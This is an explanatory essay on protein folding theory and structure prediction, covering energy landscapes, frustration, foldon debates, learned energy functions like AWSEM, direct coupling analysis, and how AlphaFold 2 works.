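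This is probably the best single piece of evidence for minimal frustration, since the simulations were not built to favour native contacts. But it covers small proteins, many of which fold unusually fast, and it depends on the accuracy of the simulated forces. It also concerns only the folding route, and non-native contacts can still slow folding. *Simple theory of protein folding kinetics* (2010) had reached a different conclusion using a simplified model meant to reproduce features of all-atom simulations. In that model, non-native contacts play a key role in the folding mechanism, which can change dramatically with their strength.

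### How frustrated are real proteins?

Researchers can also estimate frustration one contact at a time. *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* describes a method that uses a computer to replace two touching residues in a known structure with each of the other 399 possible pairs of amino acids. The contact is minimally frustrated if the real pair gives a much lower energy than most of the alternatives, and highly frustrated if most of the alternatives would be more stable.

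Ferreiro and colleagues (2007) surveyed single-domain proteins and found that about 40% of contacts were minimally frustrated (favourable), 50% were neutral and 10% were highly frustrated (unfavourable). A random sequence should not have this excess of favourable contacts, so finding roughly equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable ones would have counted against the theory.

The percentages are less impressive than they look because researchers adjusted energy functions of this kind until native structures stood out from random compact ones. That adjustment itself partly produces the excess of favourable native contacts. Parra and Ferreiro (2025), in *Frustration, dynamics and catalysis*, also acknowledge that there is no definitive way to measure local frustration in a real protein and call the method a simple heuristic.

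The location of the frustrated contacts is stronger evidence. They tend to form patches on the surface, often where the protein binds a partner, and the frustration falls when the calculation includes that partner. They are also common at the catalytic sites of enzymes. Experiments support the link with function, because mutations at catalytic sites often make an enzyme more stable but less active, whereas mutations elsewhere usually make it less stable. In one case described by Parra and Ferreiro, Sumida and colleagues used the neural network ProteinMPNN to design new sequences for the backbone of an enzyme, TEV protease, without fixing any residues. The resulting proteins were much more stable to heat but had no catalytic activity.

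### Can selection for function produce a funnel?

Natural selection presumably acts on what a protein does, and only indirectly on how well it folds. In *Funnel-like protein energy landscapes emerge from functional evolution under thermal fluctuations*, Maruyama and Kikuchi (August 2026) tested whether selection for function alone can produce minimal frustration. They simulated chains of 20 residues on a flat square lattice, with two water-avoiding and two charged residue types. A sequence's fitness was the equilibrium probability that its chain contained a small fixed pattern of residues representing an active site. The fitness measure included neither a native structure nor the ability to fold.

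The result depended on temperature, which they measured in the same units as the contact energies (the strongest contact was −3.5):

| Temperature | Sequences with high fitness | Their energy landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Common | Rugged and different for each sequence |
| 1.0 | Very rare; the best reached about 0.76 | Funnel-like, with a barrier between folded and unfolded states |
| 1.4 | None above about 0.4 | Not analysed |

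At a temperature of 1.0, the 500 fittest sequence patterns had only four kinds of native structure among them. At 0.1, Maruyama and Kikuchi sampled 200 sequences with fitness just below 0.9, because evolution need not reach maximum fitness, and found 187 different native structures. The fittest sequences at 0.1 had landscapes that sloped overall toward the native structure but were still rugged.

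Temperature determines how many competing conformations affect fitness. Suppose a conformation without the active site lies 0.5 units above the lowest energy. At a temperature of 0.1, the chain visits it less than 1% as often as the lowest-energy conformation, so it barely affects fitness. At 1.0, the chain visits it about 61% as often. To have high fitness at that temperature, a sequence must have the active site in most of its low-energy conformations or have higher energies for the ones that lack it. Selection for a small local feature therefore shapes the whole landscape.

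Ordinary mutation and selection could also find such sequences. Maruyama and Kikuchi evolved populations of 1,000 sequences at a temperature of 1.0, and two of 40 runs reached the fittest sequence known from the wider search.

Bryngelson and Wolynes had assumed minimal frustration, and Maruyama and Kikuchi's simulation suggests one way it could arise. But the model is very simple, with short, two-dimensional chains that cannot form realistic helices or sheets. Maruyama and Kikuchi calculated equilibrium energies but did not simulate folding, so they did not show that the chains with funnels fold faster.

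### Folding without a barrier

Energy landscape theory also predicts that a protein can fold without a free energy barrier, which is called downhill folding. This should happen when the native contacts are so stable that the fall in energy outweighs the loss of entropy at every stage.

Heating a protein should show whether a barrier separates its folded and unfolded states. If there is a barrier, nearly every molecule is either folded or unfolded, so all measurements should give the same melting temperature. If there is none, the structure loosens gradually, and measurements of different features should give different melting temperatures.

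The main test case for folding without a barrier is BBL, a 40-residue piece of a bacterial enzyme. Garcia-Mira and colleagues (2002) found that its apparent melting temperature depended on the technique used to measure it. Sadqi, Fushman and Muñoz (2006) then followed individual atoms with nuclear magnetic resonance and found that melting temperatures also varied widely from atom to atom. Alan Fersht's group disagreed, and argued that proteins in this family fold extremely fast but still cross a barrier.

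The dispute is hard to settle because folding with a barrier and folding without one can produce similar S-shaped unfolding curves. A formula that assumes a barrier will fit either curve, so a good fit does not prove there is one. Muñoz and Sanchez-Ruiz used a model that allows any barrier height, and it gave a height of zero for BBL. Across a set of proteins, the model's barrier heights had a correlation of 0.95 with measured folding rates. In a more recent simulation, BBL's barrier vanished in acidic conditions, which may reconcile the two sides.

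Watching individual molecules cross the barrier would help. But *When fast is better*, a review of ultrafast experiments, explains that crossings are rare and should take only a few microseconds. To observe a crossing in progress, an instrument would need to follow a single molecule in atomic detail, at intervals of less than a microsecond, for long enough to catch it.

### Funnels and foldons

The biggest dispute is whether a protein folds by many routes or one. Walter Englander and Leland Mayne hold that proteins are made of foldons, groups of residues that fold and unfold as a unit. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical foldon size at 20 to 30 residues. In the foldon view, these units form in a fixed order, with later ones building on those already in place.

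The main evidence comes from hydrogen exchange. Hydrogen atoms on a protein's backbone swap places with those in the surrounding water unless folded structure protects them. Experimenters first replace these atoms with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and then let the chain fold in ordinary water. The parts that fold early keep more of their deuterium. Experimenters stop the process at different times, cut up the chain and weigh the pieces to work out the order in which the parts folded. In cytochrome c, the same intermediates always appeared in the same order, and another protein, ribonuclease H, gave similar results. If many molecules took each of many very different routes, we would expect a much more mixed pattern.

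However, these experiments measure many molecules at once. Bustamante and colleagues say it is unclear whether the intermediates are distinct states or just a shift in the unfolded population when conditions begin to favour folding.

By 2017 the dispute was the subject of a PNAS article, *Clash between energy landscape theory and foldon-dependent protein folding*. William Eaton and Peter Wolynes defended the energy landscape view in a letter, *Theory, simulations, and experiments show that proteins fold by multiple pathways*. Experiments offer some support for their position. In *Single-molecule chemo-mechanical unfolding reveals multiple transition state barriers*, Guinn, Jagannathan and Marqusee (2015) combined mechanical force, chemical denaturant and mutations, and found more than one unfolding pathway in a small protein that appears to have only two states. Small changes in the protein's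 sequence or surroundings strongly altered how often it unfolded by each pathway.

Circular permutants also suggest that the folding order is flexible. *Take home lessons from studies of related proteins* describes work by Oliveberg and coworkers on the ribosomal protein S6. In the normal protein, structure at the transition state is spread widely across the molecule, but in one permutant it is concentrated in one part. Bustamante and colleagues argue that foldons explain why permutants can still reach the native structure, since joining the ends and cutting elsewhere may leave the foldons intact. They may be right, but a Gō model can also explain it.

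Bustamante and colleagues also object that many routes would mean many traps, so a chain would rarely reach its native structure. Traps would be a serious problem for a random sequence, but the objection applies to a natural protein only if the principle of minimal frustration is false.

The two sides agree in part. Englander and Mayne (2014), in *The nature of protein folding pathways*, themselves wrote that the two models describe different stages of folding. Wolynes and coworkers adopted the term "foldon" early and have used it in their own models. In one, Schafer, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *Discrete Kinetic Models from Funneled Energy Landscape Simulations*, divided a designed protein with four repeated sections into four foldons and calculated how the protein moves between partly folded states. Under conditions that strongly favoured folding, the third section formed first and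 the chain could then take several competing routes, whereas a single route dominated under unfolding conditions.

Researchers disagree about whether a protein's foldons, which are larger units than individual contacts, form almost exclusively in one order or to a substantial extent in several. Nobody expects two molecules to make every contact in the same order, because thermal motion is random. Four foldons could in principle form in 24 orders. Researchers could answer the question by holding one molecule under tension and watching it fold. Bustamante and colleagues describe such an experiment on calmodulin, which has four similar segments. Its partly folded states included one with only the first two segments folded and another with only the last two. A single fixed order cannot include both, unless one of them is a dead end. But this is only one protein, studied under tension, and Bustamante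 and colleagues consider the controversy unresolved.

### Does the funnel fit any outcome?

Englander and Mayne also object that the funnel picture is compatible with every realistic way of folding, even a single defined pathway. This is a fair criticism of the drawing, which is still a funnel after one adds a dip for an intermediate, a groove for a pathway or a smooth slope for downhill folding. The protein with four repeated sections had a funnelled landscape by construction, yet it unfolded mostly by one route. So a defined pathway in cytochrome c would not refute the theory, and finding several pathways in another protein would be only weak evidence for it.

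The complaint is much less convincing against the quantitative claims, which could have failed. The atomistic simulations could easily have shown that Q was a poor guide to the transition state, or that specific non-native contacts guided folding in most of the nine proteins. Gō models could have misplaced the early structure in most proteins, rather than in a few such as Im7. Downhill folding is harder to judge because the theory allows proteins to fold with or without a barrier. A useful test would have to check whether the barrier shrinks as the native structure becomes more stable.

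The exceptions weaken the theory somewhat. When α3D failed the test, the explanation was that it was designed, and when Im7 failed, the explanation was its function. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory would predict very little if every failure could be explained this way. Identifying the exceptions in advance would be more convincing. For example, researchers could use a frustration survey to pick out natural proteins that should depart from their Gō models, then measure their phi-values.

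Even that test would require knowing the native structure, because contact order, Q and the energies in a Gō model are all calculated from it. The theory's most precise predictions therefore apply only to proteins whose shape is already known.

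## Why could the theory not say which structure a sequence takes?

The formulas of energy landscape theory describe a protein with only three numbers: the entropy S₀, the roughness ΔE and the energy gap δE. The glass temperature T_g depends on the first two. Solving the earlier condition for the folding temperature T_f gives a formula that contains all three:

T_f = [δE + √(δE² − 2S₀ΔE²/k_B)] / (2S₀)

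The formulas for T_g and T_f don't include the amino acid sequence. The sequence affects these temperatures only through the three numbers, and proteins with completely different folds can have the same values. For example, sequences 4 and 5 of the 27-bead chains both have a ground state energy of −80, and their folding and glass temperatures differ by only about 2%. These figures aren't enough to work out where any bead sits in either cube, or whether the two cubes are the same.

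The formulas also assume a native structure, because δE has no value until someone has identified that structure or assumed that it exists. If the gap δE is smaller than the depth of the best random trap, the expression under the square root is negative and there is no folding temperature. The theory can therefore explain why a chain with too small a gap won't fold, but it cannot identify the lowest-energy conformation of a chain with a large gap.

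Onuchic and colleagues present the theory's need for "only a few parameters" as a strength. It needs so few because it averages over misfolded conformations and ignores which residues touch which. The theory therefore cannot predict which structure a sequence takes, since a structure prediction is more or less a list of which residues touch.

### Ranking and searching

Predicting a structure from physics requires an energy function, a formula that gives the energy of a particular sequence in a particular conformation. The function has to give the native structure a lower energy than any competing structure. Prediction also requires a search that reaches the native structure in reasonable time. Nussinov, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Structural Biology*, add a third component, the choice of a final model from the candidates the search finds.

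Ranking becomes harder as the number of competitors grows. The earlier formula for the best random trap puts the lowest energy among N competitors about ΔE√(2 ln N) below the average. A native structure therefore needs a gap of about 3.7 ΔE to beat 1,000 alternatives, and about 7.0 ΔE to beat the 37 billion compact conformations of the 60-residue chain. Schafer and colleagues use this to explain why threading, which picks the right structure from a catalogue of known ones, is fairly easy, while folding a flexible chain from scratch is much harder.

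The search also depends on the energy function. A common method, simulated annealing, starts the simulated chain hot and cools it slowly. Bryngelson and colleagues point out that this can work only if the simulated landscape is close enough to the real one, though it does not have to be an exact copy. A modeller who only wants the final structure can lower some of the barriers so that the chain moves faster than a real chain would.

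### How accurate must the energies be?

Every practical energy function contains errors, and for random chains these errors add up until prediction becomes hopeless at long lengths. The lowest-energy conformation of a random chain typically lies only about k_BT_g below the next one, regardless of the chain's length. But each contact contributes its own error, so the total error in comparing two unrelated conformations grows as the square root of the number of residues, N. Joseph Bryngelson calculated in 1994 that the chance of finding the right ground state falls as 1 − const × η√N, where η is the size of the errors, so predicting a chain four times as long requires energies twice as accurate for the same chance of success.

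*How Accurate Must Potentials Be for Successful Modeling of Protein Folding?* (Pande, Grosberg and Tanaka, 1995) showed that sequences selected for a stable native structure behave differently. The calculation used two sets of contact energies, the natural ones under which the sequence was selected and the ones a modeller uses to fold it. The result depends on the correlation g between the two sets, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

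The argument can be put in terms of the ratio r = T_f/T_g. With imperfect energies, the native gap shrinks by the factor g when measured in units of the roughness. The depth of the best trap, in the same units, stays the same. The earlier ratio of the two depths, (r + 1/r)/2, therefore also shrinks by the factor g, and the native structure remains the lowest only if

g (r + 1/r) / 2 > 1

For r = 1.6, g must exceed about 0.90, and for r = 1.3, it must exceed about 0.97. These thresholds do not depend on chain length, because r does not. For a random chain, r is so close to 1 that almost no error is tolerable.

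Pande and colleagues estimated a stricter threshold for g, about 0.95, because they also wanted the native structure to be stable at the temperature where the protein works. They concluded that random errors of about 10% in the contact energies would be tolerable. Their formula is g = 1/√(1 + σ²), where σ is the relative size of the errors. A g of 0.95 corresponds to a σ of about 0.33, so the 10% appears to be σ² rather than σ. They warned that too little was known about real proteins to give solid numbers. Errors that shift every contact energy by the same amount, or multiply them all by the same factor, do no harm.

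This result is useful for building simplified models because it means the physics need not be near-perfect. But it only sets a standard for the energy function, and the energies themselves have to come from another source.

### Known structures as memories

Some of the theorists who explained folding in general also began predicting structures very early, by learning from data. In 1989, two years after Bryngelson and Wolynes published their spin glass model, Mark Friedrichs and Peter Wolynes introduced an energy function built from known protein structures. They borrowed the idea from a type of neural network.

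The physicist John Hopfield had described that network in 1982. It consists of units S_i that are each either +1 or −1, with an energy

E = −Σ J_ij S_i S_j

Each connection J_ij is the average of the product S_i S_j over the patterns the network should store. If two units match in most of the patterns, their connection is positive, and the energy is lower when they match. A network that starts from a damaged version of a stored pattern and moves toward lower energy will usually recover the whole pattern.

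The network can store only a limited number of patterns. *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* describes how, beyond that limit, the network first settles into mixtures of several patterns. With still more patterns, it becomes a spin glass, stuck in one of a huge number of states that resemble none of the patterns.

Friedrichs and Wolynes replaced the stored patterns with known protein structures, which they called memories. The energy function in its general form is

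E = −Σ_μ Σ_(i<j) γ^μ_ij θ(r_ij − r^μ_i′j′) + V₀

The index μ runs over the memories. The distance between residues i and j is r_ij in the conformation being tested, and the corresponding distance in memory μ is r^μ_i′j′. θ is a Gaussian bump, so the energy drops when the two distances agree. The weight γ is larger when the two residues in the new sequence resemble the corresponding pair in the memory. V₀ keeps the backbone realistic. Unlike the formulas for T_f and T_g, this one depends directly on the sequence, which determines the weights.

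Each memory creates a small funnel toward its own structure. If one memory matches the sequence much better than the rest, or if several good matches agree, the small funnels combine into one large funnel. If the memories conflict, the landscape is rugged and the result depends on where the simulation starts.

In the 1989 test, the model predicted the structure of rubredoxin, a small iron-containing protein, from one species of bacterium. One of its 80 memories was the rubredoxin of another species, whose sequence differed at half of its positions, and the model found this memory despite the differences. That is closer to recognition than to folding an unfamiliar protein. As in Hopfield's network, adding more memories eventually made recall worse. With simple rules for comparing residues, the model could hold many memories, but according to Onuchic and colleagues still too few for useful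 predictions.

### Fitting the gap

The remedy was to learn the weights instead of choosing them by intuition. In landscape theory, T_f/T_g for a given chain grows with δE/ΔE, so a good energy function should make the gap δE as large as possible compared with the roughness ΔE. Richard Goldstein, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes turned this criterion into a method for fitting parameters in the early 1990s.

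The method is simplest when the energy is linear in its parameters:

E = Σ γ_i φ_i

Each φ_i is something one can measure in a conformation, such as the number of contacts between two kinds of amino acid, and γ_i is the energy of each such contact. The fit requires a set of proteins with known native structures and, for each protein, a set of misfolded conformations called decoys. From these one calculates

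A_i = ⟨φ_i⟩ − φ_i(native)

B_ij = ⟨φ_i φ_j⟩ − ⟨φ_i⟩⟨φ_j⟩

where the angle brackets are averages over the decoys. A_i is how far the decoys differ, on average, from the native structure in feature i. B_ij is the covariance of features i and j among the decoys, or how much they vary together. The gap is then Σ A_i γ_i, and the squared roughness is Σ γ_i B_ij γ_j. To maximize the gap at fixed roughness, one sets the derivative with respect to each γ_i to zero. The result is a set of linear equations, A = μBγ, where μ is a constant that only sets the unit of energy. The solution is

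γ ∝ B⁻¹A

Statisticians know this formula from Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard way of separating two groups of data.

Suppose a model has only two kinds of contact, one between water-avoiding residues and one between opposite charges. The native structure has six more of each than the average decoy, so A = (−6, −6). Among the decoys, the variance is 16 for the number of water-avoiding contacts and 4 for the number of charged contacts, and their covariance is 2. The formula gives weights in the ratio −1 to −7, so each charged contact should stabilize the chain seven times as much as a water-avoiding one. Water-avoiding contacts get less weight because their number varies so much among decoys that a high count is weak evidence of a native structure.

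With the fitted weights, the gap is 3.10 times the roughness, whereas with equal weights it would be 2.45 times. In the random energy model, this increase means that the native structure can be expected to have lower energy than all of about 120 decoys, instead of about 20.

The covariance also affects the weights. If it were 4 instead of 2, each extra charged contact in a decoy would come with one extra water-avoiding contact on average. The native structure's six extra water-avoiding contacts would then be exactly the number expected from its charged contacts. Counting them would add only noise, so they would get no weight.

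A real fit takes more work. Schafer and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with crude decoys, made by shuffling the sequence on the native structure, and uses them to calculate a first set of parameters. A simulation with these parameters produces new misfolded structures, which are the traps that this energy function creates. These become the decoys for the next round, and the process repeats until the parameters stop changing. The fit discards combinations of contacts that are too rare in the data to give reliable values, a precaution that Schafer and colleagues compare to avoiding superstitions learned from coincidence.

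The fit takes its objective from landscape theory and learns the energies from known structures. It uses no laboratory measurements of how strongly two amino acids attract each other. The learned energies for burying each amino acid still correlate with measurements of how strongly it avoids water.

### How well did it predict?

Wolynes and coworkers developed these models over more than two decades. The later versions kept memories only for short stretches of the chain and used general contact energies for residues far apart in the sequence. By 2000, one such version could predict the structures of some helical proteins without memories from related proteins. The group also made one of the best predictions for protein T0170 in the fifth round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published.

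The best-known version is AWSEM, short for "associative memory, water mediated, structure and energy model". It represents each residue by three atoms and, as *Molecular-replacement phasing using predicted protein structures from AWSEM-Suite* explains, uses one set of contact energies for all sequences. Davtyan, Schafer and colleagues (2012), in *AWSEM-MD*, tested it with three choices of memories:

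| Memories for short stretches | Result |
|---|---|
| No structures from related proteins | Somewhat better than earlier models of this type |
| Related proteins allowed among the rest | Only marginally better again |
| Related proteins only | High-resolution structures |

Without related proteins, the best structure for the smallest protein had a backbone nearly identical to the native one. For the largest protein, the best structure was broadly similar to the native one but had errors in local structure and in how its helices packed. With related proteins only, the best structures came within a few ångströms of those from MODELLER, a standard program that builds a model from a known related structure.

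These results look somewhat better than real predictions would. The score for each protein was the highest Q, or similarity to the native structure, that any simulation reached at any point, and someone who did not know the native structure could not have picked out that moment. For the designed protein Top7, AWSEM produced a structure that deviated from the native one by only 2.1 ångströms, but it also produced several with wrongly paired strands and about the same energy, so energy could not identify the correct structure. For the natural protein S6, the predictions were poor mainly because another program had guessed badly which stretches form helices and strands.

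Later results also depended heavily on extra information. *Protein Structure Prediction in CASP13 Using AWSEM-Suite* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of AWSEM that added known related structures and coevolution, the correlated changes at two positions of related sequences that often mean the positions touch. This version did much better than AWSEM alone and ranked eighth in the 2018 contest among methods for proteins without a usable known relative. A paper on its public server, *AWSEM-Suite* (2020), states that landscape theory has solved the folding problem "in the sense of the underlying physics", but that matching a sequence to its structure remains difficult in practice. This is a fair assessment from a group that had worked on both problems for decades.

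### What held these models back?

The models might have had too few parameters, a formula of the wrong form, or too little data to learn from. Chiu and Goldstein (1998), in *Optimizing energy potentials for success in protein tertiary structure prediction*, separated some of these causes with an artificial world in which the correct formula was known. Every protein was a chain of 27 residues folded into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube, and a table of 210 contact energies determined which of 103,346 possible folds had the lowest energy. They fitted the contact energies to 1,000 random sequences with known folds and tested the results on 1,000 new ones:

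| What the fit maximized | Correct among 992 candidate folds | Correct among all 103,346 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap over roughness | 97.9% | 49.8% |
| Average probability of a correct prediction | 98.9% | 61.9% |

The gap-over-roughness fit failed on half of the proteins even though its formula had exactly the right form. Part of the problem was the quantity it maximized, since a different objective did better on the same data. A very unfavourable contact makes decoys easier to reject, but it also widens the spread of their energies, which counts as roughness. The fits therefore underestimated strong repulsions. When Chiu and Goldstein corrected for this bias in their own method, its success rate rose from 61.9% to 73.6%.

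These figures are probably too pessimistic for natural proteins. The test sequences were random, so their native folds were only slightly lower in energy than the alternatives, and small errors in the energies were enough to change which fold was lowest.

Nobody knew the correct energy formula for real proteins, and its form clearly affected the predictions. An early version of the model used simple contact energies and failed to identify surfaces where two proteins bind with water between them. Garegin Papoian and Wolynes then made the energy of a contact depend on whether the residues were buried or exposed, with a separate value for pairs that interact through a water molecule. This fixed the problem and also improved predictions for single proteins. More data could not have produced this improvement in the old formula, which had no parameter for water-mediated contacts, so researchers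 had to notice the failure and add one by hand.

AWSEM has three tables of contact energies, each with 210 independent values, or about 630 in all. By 1997, researchers had determined roughly 4,000 protein structures, each with many contacts. That was probably enough data for most of these parameters, apart from the rare pairs that had to be discarded during fitting. The hand-chosen formula, with its few parameters, therefore looks like a more serious limit than the amount of data. But the two limits are hard to separate, because a much more flexible formula would have needed far more examples.

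The models also made limited use of the available data. In 1997, researchers already had about 40,000 protein sequences, ten times the number of known structures. Wolynes and coworkers could average a prediction over several related sequences, which helped cancel errors in the energies. But they could not fit the energies using sequences whose structures were unknown, because calculating A requires the native structure.

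## How did models fitted to data come to predict structures?

From about 2009, researchers found ways to learn from protein sequences whose structures were unknown. They later replaced the hand-chosen energy formula with large neural networks. By 2020 one such network, AlphaFold 2, predicted the structures of most single proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them.

The known structures are in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive founded in 1971 where experimenters deposit the atomic coordinates of the structures they solve. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, put its size at about 175,000 entries, and it has since passed 200,000.

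### Scores in the CASP contest

CASP, the contest to predict unpublished structures, has taken place every two years since 1994. Groups typically get three weeks to send in predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures. The main score is the GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of residues whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström of its measured position after the best superposition of the two structures. The other three percentages use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 55%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its residues inside the four limits scores 82.5. As a rough guide, Bouatta and colleagues say that a score of 70 means the overall fold is right, 90 means the atomic details are too, and scores above 95 are within experimental accuracy.

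Early progress came from two methods that reuse known structures. Homology modelling starts from the structure of a related protein and adjusts it to the new sequence. Fragment assembly, which the program Rosetta made popular, builds a chain out of short pieces of known structures and uses an energy function to choose among the results. It can handle proteins with no detectable relative in the PDB, which CASP calls free modelling targets, but it did so poorly. Progress slowed in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and then the scores on these hard targets rose steeply:

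| Round | Best median score, hard targets | Same group, all targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (CASP12) | about 40 | not given |
| 2018 (CASP13), AlphaFold | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| 2020 (CASP14), AlphaFold 2 | 87 | 92.4 |

The proteins change from round to round, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the rises are much too large for the change in proteins to explain. Bouatta and colleagues credit most of the decade's progress to deep learning and to a method from statistical physics for analyzing coevolution.

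### Separating direct contacts from indirect ones

If two residues touch in the native structure and a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may be less stable until a second mutation makes the other smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Biologists can look for such pairs in an alignment, a table with one related protein per row and corresponding positions in the same column.

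Simple correlations between columns turned out to be a poor guide to contacts. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also be correlated, even when they are far apart. Direct coupling analysis, which Martin Weigt, Terence Hwa and colleagues introduced in 2009, deals with this by fitting a model of the whole sequence at once. The model gives every possible sequence a₁, …, a_L a probability:

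P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) exp[ Σ_i h_i(a_i) + Σ_(i<j) J_ij(a_i, a_j) ]

The field h_i(a) describes how strongly position i favours amino acid a on its own. The coupling J_ij(a, b) describes how strongly positions i and j favour the combination of a and b beyond what their fields account for. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this a Potts model, which extends the two-state spins of a magnet to many states, here 21 (the twenty amino acids and a gap).

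Fitting sets h and J so that the model reproduces the frequency f_i(a) of each amino acid at each position in the alignment and the frequency f_ij(a, b) of each combination of amino acids at each pair of positions. Of the many distributions that reproduce these frequencies, the Potts model has the highest entropy, so it adds as few assumptions as possible to the data.

An exact fit is out of reach because Z is a sum over all sequences, around 10¹³² of them for a protein of 100 residues. The simplest approximation starts from the covariances

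C_ij(a, b) = f_ij(a, b) − f_i(a) f_j(b)

and inverts the matrix they form:

J_ij(a, b) ≈ −(C⁻¹)_ij(a, b)

The energy function fit γ ∝ B⁻¹A inverted a covariance matrix for a similar reason. Here the inversion removes any correlation that follows from other correlations.

Suppose three positions, A, B and C, each have two equally common options. The correlation is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. Inverting the correlation matrix gives couplings of 0.67 for A and B, 0.67 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. The last coupling is zero because the links through B fully account for the correlation between A and C (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). If that correlation were 0.5 instead, all three couplings would be 0.5, and A and C would count as a direct pair.

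Researchers reduce each pair's table of couplings to a single strength and take the strongest pairs as likely contacts. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs with 400 independent couplings each, or almost two million parameters. Fitting that many requires a large family of varied sequences and a penalty against large couplings. Near-identical sequences add little information, so researchers give them less weight. Even then, some strong couplings have other causes, such as contacts between two copies of the same protein.

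The exponent, with its sign reversed, is an energy of the same general form as that of a spin glass or a Hopfield network. Direct coupling analysis infers the couplings from averages, the reverse of the usual calculation in statistical mechanics. Its energy also depends on the sequence, with the fold held fixed, whereas the energy functions of the previous section depend on the conformation of a fixed sequence.

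Statistical theories and learned models are therefore not sharply distinct. Bryngelson and Wolynes's 1987 model and direct coupling analysis both derive from the physics of disordered magnets. The 1987 model kept only the statistics of the interaction energies, which discards the information about which residues touch. Direct coupling analysis recovers that information by estimating every coupling separately for one protein family.

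### The first AlphaFold

A list of likely contacts has errors and gaps, but real contacts form patterns. Two neighbouring strands of a sheet, for example, produce a line of contacts, so an isolated contact far from any line is more likely to be an error. Researchers began to treat the table of couplings as an image and trained neural networks from computer vision to convert it into a table of distances between residues. The training examples came from the PDB, so what a network learned from one protein family could improve its predictions for another. Direct coupling analysis, by contrast, fits a new model to each family.

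DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which entered CASP in 2018, worked in this way. For every pair of residues, it predicted a probability p_ij(d) for each range of distance d. In simplified form, these probabilities define an energy

E = −Σ_(i<j) ln p_ij(d_ij)

which is low when the distances in a conformation are the ones the network considers likely. AlphaFold then adjusted the chain by gradient descent until this energy stopped falling. As *Before and after AlphaFold2* puts it, the network learned a potential specific to each protein. AWSEM, by contrast, used the same contact energies for all proteins.

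On the hard targets, AlphaFold's summed z-score, which measures how far a group's predictions are above the average group's, was 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up. But its median accuracy score on these targets was 58.9, which meant that the overall fold was often wrong. One weakness was that the network predicted each distance separately, so the distances could contradict one another. A separate step then had to find a chain that fitted them as well as possible, and nothing learned in that step could improve the network.

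### AlphaFold 2, step by step

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced the whole design. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a single network that takes in an alignment and outputs the coordinates of every atom except hydrogen. Training could then adjust all its parts together to reduce the error in the final structure.

To prepare the network's inputs, a program first searches large databases for sequences related to the target. One, built for the purpose, contained 2.2 billion protein sequences in 66 million families. Many of the sequences came from unidentified microbes in soil and seawater. The network stores the resulting alignment as a table with a list of numbers for each residue of each sequence. A second table, the pair representation, has a list of numbers for each pair of residues in the target. If the PDB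 contains related structures, the network can use a few as templates.

**The Evoformer.** The two tables pass through 48 blocks of the same design, each with its own weights. Much of the work in a block is done by attention, an operation that updates each item with a weighted average over other items. For residues i and j in one row of the alignment, the weight is

w_ij ∝ exp(q_i · k_j / √c + b_ij)

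The network calculates the query q_i and the key k_j, each a list of c numbers, from the current contents of the table. Residue i then receives Σ_j w_ij v_j, where v_j is a third list calculated from residue j. The term b_ij comes from the pair representation, so a pair that already looks close in space can exchange more information. The network also applies attention down the columns, between different sequences.

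Each block also uses the alignment to update the pairs, through an outer product. For each pair of positions, the block multiplies every number for one position by every number for the other within each sequence, then averages the products over all the sequences. If the numbers only recorded which amino acid each sequence has at each position, the averages would be the pair frequencies f_ij(a, b) that direct coupling analysis starts from. AlphaFold 2 repeats the operation in every block on numbers it has already refined, and has no fixed formula for what counts as a coupling.

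The triangle updates then work on the pairs alone. Distances in space must be consistent: if residue i is 5 ångströms from k, and k is 6 ångströms from j, then i and j can be at most 11 ångströms apart. One kind of update therefore changes the entry for each pair using all the triangles that contain it. Leaving out some scaling steps, it is

z_ij ← z_ij + Σ_k a_ik b_jk

where a and b are numbers calculated from the pair entries for (i, k) and (j, k). Nothing in this formula enforces the triangle inequality. It only brings together the entries that the inequality involves, and training determines what the network does with them. Jumper and colleagues found that the network could reach high accuracy with this update alone or with a version of attention based on triangles, though both together worked better.

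The next part, the structure module, places the residues in space. It treats each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle of three atoms and starts with all the triangles at the same point and in the same orientation. At each step, it calculates how far to shift and turn each triangle, using an attention operation that takes account of the triangles' positions. Small additional networks predict the side-chain angles.

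The module does not force neighbouring residues to stay joined while it predicts a structure, so each part of the chain can move independently. A real chain would have to move as a whole to correct an error in the middle. An explicit physical energy is used only at the end, when a conventional energy function called Amber corrects the bonds. This step does not make the structures measurably more accurate.

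**The loss.** Training compares the predicted structure with the measured one by looking at every atom from the position of every residue:

error = average over k and i of min(‖x_i^(k) − y_i^(k)‖, d_max)

Here x_i^(k) and y_i^(k) are the predicted and measured positions of atom i in coordinates fixed to residue k. The cap d_max stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. Comparing positions this way distinguishes a structure from its mirror image, which comparing distances can't do because both structures have the same distances.

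The network feeds its output back in as an additional input and runs again, a process called recycling. The standard setup uses four passes. The network also predicts its own accuracy for each residue as a score on the lDDT, a 0-to-100 measure of how well the distances to nearby atoms match those in the experimental structure. Over 10,795 protein chains, the predicted and true scores had a correlation of 0.76.

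### Training and results

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures in the PDB up to April 2018. They also used sequences without known structures, in two ways. They hid some amino acids in each alignment and trained the network to fill them in, which trains it to pick up correlations between positions. They also had a first version of the network predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained the final version on a mixture of 75% predicted and 25% measured examples. The network reached high accuracy without this second step, but the step improved its accuracy considerably.

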